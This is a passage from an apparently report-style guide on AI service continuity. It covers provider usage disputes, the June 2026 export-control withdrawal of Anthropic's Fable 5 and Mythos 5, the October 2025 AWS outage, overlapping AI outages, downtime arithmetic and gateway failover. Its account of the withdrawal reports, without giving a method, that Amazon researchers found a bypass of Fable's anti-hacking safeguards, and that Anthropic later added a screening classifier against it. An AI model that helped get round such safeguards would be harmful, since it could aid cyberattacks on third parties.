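Changing provider may not end such a disagreement. OpenAI initially accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then amended its agreement to add protections against surveillance after a backlash from staff and the public. O'Brien and Toropin reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The Pentagon had rejected one supplier over its limits on use, and the replacement soon asked for some of the same limits. A customer choosing a fallback should therefore compare providers' usage rules as well as the quality of their answers.

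The hypothetical home insurer could face a milder version of this problem. Suppose its provider began requiring a person to check every claim letter the model registered. Checking 600 letters a day at two minutes each would take 20 hours, or the work of about three clerks. The insurer still has ten clerks who can do this, so it could comply at once and decide later whether to switch models. If it had let them go, it would have to break the provider's rules, stop registering claims or switch models in a hurry.

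The contract can give the insurer time to make that decision. The insurer could ask for several months' notice of any new restriction, and for the right to keep using the model under the old rules while it moves to another. Amodei offered Anthropic's help with the Pentagon's transition even during their bitter dispute, but he did so voluntarily, and a customer in that position would be safer with the same promise in its contract.

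## Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are withdrawn worldwide, June 2026

On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide, three days after releasing them. The US Commerce Department had ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Fable's users had no notice, whereas the Pentagon's staff had 180 days to stop using Claude.

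Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong protections against misuse and was meant for everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity work under the Project Glasswing programme.

| Date (US Eastern time) | What happened |
|---|---|
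| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| 12 June, 9:59 pm | Fable stops answering one programmer's test requests |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services |

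### The evening of 12 June

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" wherever located. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the passage. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Lutnick also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply.

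HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes, which would have run out at 6:51 pm if counted from the letter's arrival. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, and it got replies for another three hours. Perhaps the 90 minutes started later, or Anthropic shut the models down in stages. Even with the extra three hours, customers could not have tested a replacement. The last reply came just before three on Saturday morning in London, so a British company that didn't watch its systems at weekends would probably have found out on Monday.

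### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, or any company incorporated elsewhere. The rules therefore covered a German engineer in Ohio on a temporary visa, as well as some of Anthropic's employees, so blocking internet traffic from abroad would not have been enough.

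Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A provider knows which account an API key belongs to but usually knows nothing about the person typing. If the hypothetical home insurer were American, Anthropic could confirm that from its contract, but it could not tell whether the clerk reading the model's output was Canadian. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because criminal penalties were possible. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

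On 26 June the department avoided the nationality problem for Mythos by naming organisations. Lutnick's second letter exempted a list of "trusted partners", along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic could check customers' names against a list, but it could not check their nationality. But the first customers to regain access were American firms and agencies. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, was evaluating the two models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

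### The dispute over the safeguards

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards against helping hackers. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. According to Reddie, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, though Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* notes that Amazon would not confirm the details.

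David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that an unnamed official had accused the company of "recklessness". The formal ground was instead Lutnick's warning of an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence would use or obtain the models, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

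Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and had turned up only minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It argued that if models were generally recalled over such findings, no provider could release anything new. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process set out in law.

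Both sides agree that the bypass worked but disagree about how much it mattered. Anthropic later reported that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran that test itself, in its own defence. But it also said that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined the safeguards from before and after the order and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own specialists did not share the alarm.

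The government's better argument is that the two models are very similar, so a complete bypass of Fable's safeguards would have given the public something close to Mythos. Anthropic says Mythos beats all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Nobody had found a complete bypass, but three days after launch officials could not be sure that nobody would. That explains some urgency, but not why the order also covered allies who were using Mythos for defence. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, made that objection in the Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) and called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose.

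The order also came while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon's ban in court. Hegseth celebrated the order, though the administration denied any link between the two. But Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) later reported that personality differences had made the clash worse, and that Anthropic's Tom Brown had repaired relations in several conversations with Lutnick and the national cyber director. Lutnick had sent the June order to Amodei and the letter lifting it to Brown, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In mid-June, customers could have learned little from the technical evidence about how long the models would be gone.

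### The letter as a legal tool

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The Export Administration Regulations, the American rules on exporting goods, software and technical knowledge, give the department this power. The requirement applies at once, and the department does not have to consult anyone outside or publish the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The process therefore had no step that could have alerted customers before the order was issued.

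Officials had used such letters before, mainly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Brian Egan, in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), accepts that the tool is familiar but calls this order's breadth unprecedented, because it covered every non-American in the world. He also finds it unclear why only Anthropic received such a letter. The breadth looks even odder given the provision Lutnick cited, which deals with military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. The order also applied to Canadians.

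A more basic doubt is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. The rules treat "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Handing over the model's weights would probably count as a release, but an API user never receives them. The department said in a 2016 rule that potential access alone is not a release, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service that the rules don't cover. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export control, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

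The government would probably argue that access to Fable gives away some of the technology if a foreign laboratory can copy much of the model's ability through distillation, the risk that IDC saw behind OpenAI's break with Cursor. The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls this argument unconvincing, because the rules on releases to foreigners exclude compiled software, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from that too. Rozenshtein suggests that particular answers useful for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole. He still thinks the order had a more plausible legal basis than the Pentagon's supply-chain label.

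These doubts did not help customers in June. A provider facing criminal penalties will comply before it argues, and Anthropic negotiated instead of suing.

### What customers could use instead

Anthropic's other models kept running. Willison's script received an error that named Claude Opus 4.8 as a replacement. Customers could restore service by changing the model name in their requests. They kept the same contract and API key, so they did not need to approve a new supplier.

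If the home insurer had moved its claim letters from Opus to Fable on 10 June, its software would have started getting errors on Saturday because Fable was unavailable. Software that only retries would have left the letters in a queue until someone looked. Changing the model name back to Opus takes minutes, and the insurer would know how well Opus read its letters because Opus had been doing the job until Wednesday. It would be worse off if it had already deleted the old instructions and test results, so it makes sense to keep the previous model ready for at least a month or two after an upgrade.

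That fallback works when an order concerns particular models, but it would not have helped the federal agencies that had to drop all of Anthropic's products in February.

Customers who bought the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft lost access too, because the licence requirement applied to the models themselves, wherever they ran. A second route to the same model had given some protection to OpenAI's customers in 2023 and to Windsurf in 2025. On 30 June Anthropic promised its direct customers access the next day but told cloud customers only that it would restore theirs "as quickly as possible". A company that used Claude through Amazon as protection against trouble at Anthropic therefore lost Fable on the same evening as direct customers and had to wait longer to get it back.

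People who wanted Fable for abilities other models lacked had no good substitute. A researcher told Ynetnews that a day and a half with the model had advanced her work in ways that would otherwise have taken much longer (*US move to restrict Anthropic models turns AI race into geopolitical test*). Cybersecurity executives asked the administration to lift the order and warned that keeping it could help America's adversaries (ABC News, *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models*, 2026).

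Still, the models had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone can have relied on them for essential work. The same order against a model that companies had used for a year would have done far more damage.

#### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose, California, company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. Some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. The company asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable, which it called "integral to building and operating its platform", and argued that the order went beyond the export-control statute.

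The complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". That is hard to accept in full, since Legion could have used Fable for no more than three days and its Canadian staff still had Opus. The complaint's argument that a company cannot win back competitive ground lost during a suspension is stronger, though any rival that relied on Claude had lost the same model.

The department lifted the order a week after Legion sued, which gave Legion most of what it wanted. No judge is known to have ruled on whether the order was lawful, so the department could send another such letter without a precedent against it. The case also gives customers little reason to include a lawsuit in a continuity plan, because even this urgent one took eleven days to file, and the government had not responded by the time Anthropic and Lutnick were close to settling the matter themselves.

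#### Did customers move to rivals?

Nobody appears to have published figures showing that customers left Anthropic because of the order. The evidence from that month consists of warnings. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote, "You can't rely on something that could be switched off", according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). The article suggested that companies already reluctant to sign long contracts now had another reason to spread their AI work among several providers.

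A large shift to other providers was unlikely in so short a time. Companies seldom switch even over a year, and these customers could fall back on Opus within minutes. Moving to OpenAI or Google would not have removed the risk, because both are American and subject to the same export rules. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a research centre in Washington, told Axios that customers would expect their future models to run into the same trouble. He saw an advantage for open-weight models, which no government can switch off remotely.

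The effect may show up over years instead. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls lead buyers to choose other suppliers and other countries to develop their own technology. He cites night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption as past examples. But he considers unrestricted access to AI dangerous, and he admits that he has no clearly better policy to offer.

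### What had changed when Fable came back

Anthropic restored Fable with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks those that look dangerous. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and debugging. When that happens, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

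So a customer that asks for Fable sometimes gets a different model, and this has happened more often since July. The insurer would hardly notice, because claim letters seldom look like hacking. A company that uses Fable to repair its software could see quality vary between requests. It should record which model produced each answer and run its acceptance tests again, even though the model's name and weights are the same as in June. Customers with strict confidentiality rules should also check whether those rules allow Anthropic to keep their data for 30 days, a requirement it introduced with Fable so that it could investigate attempts to get round the safeguards.

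Subscribers ended up with rather better pricing than Anthropic had first planned. In June it planned to include Fable in paid plans for only about two weeks and then charge for it by use. After the interruption, it let subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on the model until 7 July, extended the offer several times, and on 20 July made Fable a standard part of its more expensive plans. A company that had budgeted for the original charges would have overestimated its costs, though one that had relied on the first two weeks of free access would have lost most of that time.

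### Reviews, further orders and a lawsuit to stop development

An executive order of 2 June had set up cooperation between the government and AI companies on new models, but the Financial Times noted that it gave officials no power to stop a release. Under the resulting review, which HSF Kramer describes as voluntary, the government sees powerful new models before the public does. After the Fable episode, Anthropic promised American officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with its engineers available during the tests.

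Such reviews should catch some problems before customers depend on a model, and a late launch is much less disruptive than a withdrawal. But the reviews can't guarantee that a model will stay available. The American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable's safeguards before its release, and the order still came on the fourth day. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November, apparently without a repeat.

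Anthropic is the only provider publicly known to have received an order of this kind. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans in June to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. However, HSF Kramer mentions reports in July that officials were intervening in the release of another new model. The department keeps its letters private, so customers would learn of a second order only if the provider announced it, someone leaked it, or a model disappeared.

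The administration's approach has been volatile, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). By early September Lutnick was describing Anthropic as "back on the right side". But in October the Pentagon's Emil Michael said export controls could keep AI laboratories in line (Stan, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, 2026). Michael does not run export policy, but his remark suggests that at least one senior official sees the letters as a way to influence how providers behave in general. If others agree, a customer could lose a model because of a quarrel unrelated to the model's safety.

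Courts could also stop a provider's work. On 12 November 2026 the consumer-rights group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, November 2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

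If the nonprofits won everything they asked for, five of the largest American developers would have to stop development at the same time, and a customer with contracts at three of them would be no better protected than a customer with one. Models already on sale would probably stay available, because the request concerns development, but their successors would not arrive. Halting a whole industry under a state business law would be an extraordinary step for a judge, and the companies would appeal at once. Customers would probably have months to prepare during public hearings, or at least weeks if the nonprofits sought a temporary order.

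## The AWS outage of October 2025 and outages that hit several AI services at once

A court order that stopped several AI developers at once would be a common-cause failure, but no judge has yet issued one. Technical outages have often disabled several supposedly separate services together, and engineers record them to the minute, so they are the best evidence of how such failures spread and how long recovery takes. One of the largest began late on 19 October 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

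### An empty address record

AWS groups its data centres into regions, and the most popular region is in Northern Virginia. Customers there can rent DynamoDB, a database that AWS's own services also use to keep track of their work. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. Software keeps DynamoDB's hundreds of thousands of DNS records up to date.

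AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how that software failed. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. Each copy runs in a separate group of data centres, so that the others can carry on if one fails. That night two of the copies got in each other's way:

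1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but it ran unusually slowly.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, so nothing stopped it.
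4. The second Enactor then deleted plans that were long out of date, including the one that had just come into use.

The deletion emptied DynamoDB's address record and left the Enactors unable to apply another plan, so engineers had to make the repair by hand. From 11:48 pm Pacific time, programs could not open new connections to DynamoDB at its usual address in the region. Having three Enactors protected AWS against losing a building but not against a flaw in the code, because all three ran the same code on the same records.

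### Why the first repair was not enough

Engineers traced the problem to the address record within 50 minutes and restored it by 2:25 am. Customers could reach DynamoDB normally by 2:40 am, but AWS dates the end of the disruption to 2:20 pm. The failure had meanwhile spread to services that relied on the database, and then to services that relied on those.

| Service | What it does | Why it failed | Recovered (Pacific time, 20 October) |
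|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | Stores data | Empty address record | 2:40 am |
| Amazon Connect | Runs call centres | Faults in the load balancers and Lambda | 1:20 pm |
| EC2 | Rents out servers | Lost track of which machines could host new servers | 1:50 pm |
| Network Load Balancer | Spreads traffic over many servers | Took healthy servers out of use | 2:09 pm |
| Lambda | Runs customers' small programs on demand | Lost the database, then ran short of servers | 2:15 pm |

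Much of the later trouble began with EC2. Its control system checks in with every physical machine every few minutes, and a machine that misses its checks can't host new servers. The checks need DynamoDB, so machines kept missing them throughout the first failure. When DynamoDB came back, the control system tried to re-register them all at once. There were so many that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue, and the system stopped making progress.

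AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Engineers tried several remedies, and at 4:14 am they began to limit incoming work and restart parts of the control system. By 5:28 am every machine was back on the list. But a backlog of network settings had built up, so some new servers started without a working connection until 10:36 am.

The load balancers, which test the servers behind them and stop using any that fail, then made matters worse. The unconnected servers alternately failed and passed the tests, and the extra work slowed the testing system. That triggered an automatic failover, which removed more capacity, some of it healthy. Engineers ended the errors by switching off the automatic failover at 9:36 am.

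Servers that were already running stayed healthy all night, so a company with enough spare servers switched on could keep working. Companies that planned to start extra servers in an emergency got an "insufficient capacity" error. Windsurf had the same trouble in June 2025, when other suppliers of Claude could not give it enough capacity at a few days' notice. A fallback that needs new capacity on the day may fail because other customers need it too.

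### Customers outside the region

Companies often spread systems across regions so that one failure can't affect them all, but several of AWS's worldwide functions depended on Northern Virginia. Some customers could not sign in to AWS's control panel from other regions. For about an hour and a half, users of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not log in with one common kind of password in any region, because a defect made Redshift look up users' groups in Northern Virginia. A German retailer with all its data in Frankfurt could have lost access to its sales reports from 8:47 to 10:20 on Monday morning.

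The AWS support centre switched to another region as intended, but a system that held account details then returned invalid responses, and the centre locked out legitimate customers. Its designers had planned for that system to return no response, but not for it to return a wrong one. Software that calls an AI model often has the same gap, so a decline in the quality of the model's answers can go unnoticed.

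Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them during the outage, although changes were slow to copy to and from Northern Virginia. InfoQ (2025) reported that the outage set off a debate among engineers about using several regions or leaving the public cloud altogether. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier DynamoDB failure in the same part of the United States, in September 2015, which also took down other services.

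### ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on 3 September 2026

Three of the best-known AI services had trouble on the same Thursday morning. The timing comes from the companies' notices and statements, as reported in Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* (2026) and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026).

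| Service | Began (Pacific time) | Ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 am | 9:16 am | Infrastructure problems |
| Grok | 6:30 am | About 10:07 am | Outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | About 7:43 am | 9:55 am | "A routing error" |

Claude and Grok probably failed for the same reason. SpaceX's AI division, which makes Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. Anthropic is one of those partners, and in the spring it agreed to rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. According to IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), Claude's API returned overload errors, which a sudden loss of machines would produce. Anthropic has not confirmed the link. Its published start time for the outage is seven minutes earlier than Grok's, but status pages often give only rough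 start times, so the gap is weak evidence against a shared cause.

No public evidence shows that ChatGPT shared a component with the other two. Its problems started more than an hour later, and OpenAI attributed them to its own routing. Some people on X suggested that users of Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, but the routing mistake could also have been a coincidence. Others blamed Microsoft's cloud, but Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* (2026) found no entry for the suspected region in Microsoft's incident log for that day. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were working normally.

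Services can also fail together because they are busiest at the same hours. On a Tuesday in June 2024, ChatGPT went down at 7:33 am Pacific time, and Claude and the AI search service Perplexity had shorter problems that morning, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). It was working time in both America and Europe, when any provider short of capacity is most likely to fail.

Whether the 3 September outages disrupted a Claude customer depended on its fallback. Grok would have been useless. Google reported no outage of Gemini, though some users complained of slow or failed answers. OpenAI's API would probably have worked too, since OpenAI listed only parts of ChatGPT and Codex as affected. Customers whose software could switch to that API were better off than those who had bought ChatGPT subscriptions as a backup for their staff.

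A customer who bought Claude through Amazon or Google may have escaped as well, because IsDown lists only Anthropic's own website and API among the affected services. Buying that way protects against lost machines but not against Anthropic's mistakes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a 2025 fault that sent some requests to the wrong group of servers. It affected customers on Anthropic's own platform, Google's cloud and Amazon's, although it touched fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google's. Anthropic fixed it on its own platform and Google's by 16 September and on Amazon's two days later. The June 2026 export order also cut off every route to Fable 5.

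Customers learned much less about the 3 September outages than AWS's customers did about the October 2025 outage. AWS promises a public account of every large failure and keeps it online for at least five years. Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester told ITPro that companies can't judge the risk of a repeat when several providers fail together and nobody establishes a common cause. Anthropic's 2025 account shows that an AI provider can publish this kind of detail. Customers with large contracts could ask for it in writing.

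### How often AI services fail

Ookla, which owns the outage-reporting site Downdetector, studied 3.72 million problem reports that Americans filed between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. The reports covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the clouds of Amazon and Microsoft. Ookla looked for days on which a service drew more than ten times its median number of reports. The four AI services had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026).

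Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. Claude therefore accounts for most of the rise, and without it the total for early 2026 is 12. Ookla counts each service separately, so two services failing on one date add two days to the total. The maximum for four services in a quarter is 360 days, and 51 is 14% of that.

Ookla's method also exaggerates Claude's rise. Hardly anyone reported problems with Claude for about the first 195 of the 471 days, until mid-July 2025. Claude's median day, the 236th when the days are ranked by number of reports, must therefore be one of the quieter days after July. Ten times that day's reports is a low threshold for a service that gained users so fast. In March 2026 Claude drew almost three times as many reports as in February, and some of that increase would have come from new users even if the service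 had failed no more often. Claude very likely did become less reliable as it grew, but 39 days to ChatGPT's two does not mean that it was nearly twenty times worse.

User reports have other limits. NoCode.tech points out that they do not measure what happened on the servers, uptime or the length of an outage, and that Ookla's data cover only the United States. Services with many users also tend to draw more reports. On 3 September ChatGPT drew more than 35,000 reports at its peak and Claude about 1,400, according to Notebookcheck, though Claude's official incident lasted longer. Businesses that use an API may file no report, because their software detects the failure and their staff call the provider.

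IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) lists fast growth, failures at cloud companies and the complexity of AI agents, which call many services during one task, as causes of outages. Ookla counts the AWS outage of 20 October 2025 and a Microsoft cloud failure nine days later among the events that AI users noticed.

Providers' own figures suit a continuity plan better. Notebookcheck found that, for the 90 days to early September 2026, Anthropic reported 99.5% availability for its API, while OpenAI reported 99.94% for its APIs and 99.64% for ChatGPT. These figures also need checking. OpenAI showed 100% for Codex on the day after a two-hour incident that affected four parts of it, so its figure apparently leaves out some partial failures. An organisation that logs its own failed requests will have a better figure within a few months.

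### Separate systems with the same weaknesses

*The AI resilience challenge*, a report that the Swiss insurer Zurich wrote with researchers from the University of St. Gallen and released in late November 2026, distinguishes two ways in which AI failures spread. The first, concentration, is the kind seen in Memphis. The second, correlation, can happen without a shared supplier or an outage. Two models trained on similar data can make the same mistake, and companies that use them may then face similar complaints or lawsuits at the same time. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a policy note about the financial system, also treats concentration and the similarity of models as separate dangers.

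The report draws on interviews with 50 people, 36 of them Zurich executives, between July and September, so it mainly records what one insurer's managers worry about. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that it does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. Zurich also sells insurance against business risks, although the report says insurance can't replace reducing the risk or absorb every very large loss.

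The report sorts risks by how well people understand them and how far losses could spread. An outage at a shared provider falls in the second of its four zones, where the cause is clear but many companies suffer at once. The fourth covers failures whose size and causes nobody can work out beforehand. The report predicts that insurers will react early to growing danger by raising premiums, lowering limits or excluding AI. Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, cites a Reuters report from August that insurers such as QBE and Beazley were mostly clarifying how existing cyber policies apply to AI, which suggests that this reaction had not yet begun.

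Zurich advises companies to trace their dependence beyond their direct suppliers and to test whether they can switch to an alternative. An organisation can also use its acceptance tests to check whether two models tend to make mistakes on the same inputs. Suppose the home insurer runs its 300 old claim letters through two models, and each gets nine policy numbers wrong. If the mistakes were unrelated, the two lists of errors would usually not overlap. If five letters appear on both, the models share a weakness, perhaps with an old style of policy number. Using one model to check the other would then miss more than half of its errors.

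### How much a second provider helps

A short calculation shows why shared causes of outages matter. A provider that is down 0.5% of the time, as Anthropic's API was by its own figures, is down for about 44 of the 8,760 hours in a year.

If a customer adds a second provider that is just as reliable and fails independently, both would be down together 0.5% of 0.5% of the time, which is 0.0025%, or an average of about 13 minutes a year. If outages last a couple of hours each, both services would fail together for about an hour once every four or five years.

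If instead 10% of each provider's downtime comes from causes that hit both, the shared part is 0.05% of the time, or 4.4 hours a year. The remaining 0.45% at each provider is independent and overlaps for about 11 minutes a year. Both providers are therefore down at once for about 4.6 hours a year, 21 times as long as if all their outages were independent.

| Share of downtime with a common cause | Both providers down, per year |
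|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 25% | 11 hours |

The second provider still removes about 90% of the downtime in the 10% case. But almost all the downtime that remains is shared, so choosing a second provider that uses a different data centre matters far more than choosing one that is slightly more reliable than the first.

The 10% is an assumption, and the true share depends on the pair of services. Claude and Grok were down together for 2 hours 46 minutes on 3 September, about a quarter of the nearly 11 hours of API downtime that Anthropic's published figure implies for the 90 days. If Memphis caused both failures, the share of downtime with a common cause was well above 10% for that pair in that quarter. Over several years it would probably be lower, because this quarter was chosen for its well-known joint outage.

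Adding a third provider with the same weak point would not reduce the 4.4 hours of shared downtime. A less reliable fallback can help more if it shares nothing with the others. An open-weight model on the customer's own machines might be down 2% of the time, or more than 170 hours a year. If its failures are unrelated, all three would be down together for only about five and a half minutes a year. Notebookcheck recommends running a model on one's own hardware for the same reason, but warns that small models don't match the large cloud ones. A customer can use its acceptance tests to check whether the model is good enough for the work.

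For many services, the difference between 13 minutes and 4.6 hours doesn't matter. The home insurer allows two working days for a claim letter, so it could wait the full 4.6 hours. A hospital switchboard or a fraud check on card payments could not, so their operators would have reason to pay for a fallback on separate hardware.

### Planning for outages and for governance failures

The same arithmetic applies to governance failures, though nobody has reliable numbers for it. If two providers each had a 2% chance in any year of becoming unusable for more than a month, and those risks were independent, the chance of both failing in the same year would be 1 in 2,500. If a tenth of the risk were common to both, the chance would rise to about 1 in 430. Two American providers may well share more than a tenth of their risk, since the same export rules apply to both.

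A customer can use one list of shared dependencies for both kinds of failure if it records each item's owner and location. Claude's users could lose the capacity in Memphis through a power fault or a dispute between Anthropic and SpaceX.

Rehearsals also help with both, particularly if they include the return to normal. AWS's engineers lost hours to a backlog that formed only after they had fixed the original fault, and customers can face a smaller version of this problem. If the insurer's model were unavailable for two working days, 400 letters would build up. Sending them all at once could exceed the insurer's request limit, at a time when other customers were also sending their backlogs. A rehearsal would show how fast the insurer can safely clear the queue, and whether staff know which letters the clerks have already registered.

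A technical outage and a provider's decision to cut off a customer differ most in whether the provider wants to restore service. AWS's engineers worked through the night to fix the October 2025 outage, and nearly all of AWS's customers had their service back within 15 hours, although AWS was still repairing some Redshift databases early the next morning. Anthropic, by contrast, had decided to end Windsurf's access to Claude, and Windsurf waited about six weeks to get it back.

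Waiting is therefore a sensible first response to an outage but a poor one to a governance failure. On 3 September most customers who did nothing had a working model again before lunch in California, sooner than they could have tested a new one. The customer's plan should state how long to wait and what would end the wait early. The insurer might wait one working day if the provider has admitted a fault and its API returns overload errors. If the API rejects the insurer's key or returns an error saying the model is no longer available, and the provider announces no fault, the insurer should start moving to its second model that morning.

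## Switching to another vendor's model: what tests and migrations show

A customer that loses its provider can send its requests to another company's model within seconds if it has prepared the software. Adapting to the new model is harder, because it makes different mistakes and some of what the customer built stays with the old provider.

### How a gateway moves the work

A gateway is a program that sits between a company's applications and the models. It holds API keys for several providers and a list of models in order of preference. LiteLLM and Portkey are widely used examples, and the reseller OpenRouter offers the same function as a service. When the preferred model stops answering, a well-built gateway does the following:

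1. It detects the failure from an error message, a notice that the customer has exceeded its request limit, or silence beyond a set time.
2. It tries again a few times and waits longer before each attempt.
3. If the failures continue, a circuit breaker stops all calls to that provider for a while, so that users don't wait for answers that won't come.
4. It rewrites the request in the next provider's format and sends it there with the conversation so far.
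5. It runs health checks, which are small test requests to the failed provider, and returns the work once they succeed.

The gateway can translate plain text easily. OpenAI's format puts the application's standing instructions in the list of messages and Anthropic's keeps them separate, so the gateway only has to move them. Tool requests are harder to translate. A tool is a function that the model can ask the application to run, such as looking up an order, and each vendor has its own format for these requests. *RLM-Cascade* (Wu, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway built at PayPal that combines Claude Opus with a cheaper DeepSeek model. It sends every request that involves tools straight to Opus, because the DeepSeek model did not reliably follow Anthropic's tool format.

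Gateways also have faults of their own. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) collects five, three of them from LiteLLM's public bug reports. In one, the gateway mislabelled pieces of two tool requests, and the application joined them into a single unreadable request. The error message appeared only on the next turn and suggested a network problem. In another, the gateway counted requests in progress but did not lower the count when a provider failed. After enough failures it rejected every new request, although none were in progress. This bug appears only when a provider is failing, which is when customers most need the gateway.

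Every request passes through the gateway, so a fault there can cut off all the models at once. Running two copies of the gateway doesn't help against a bug they share, as AWS found with its three Enactors. The most important application is safer if it also has a simple way to call one provider directly.

### Carrying a conversation to another model

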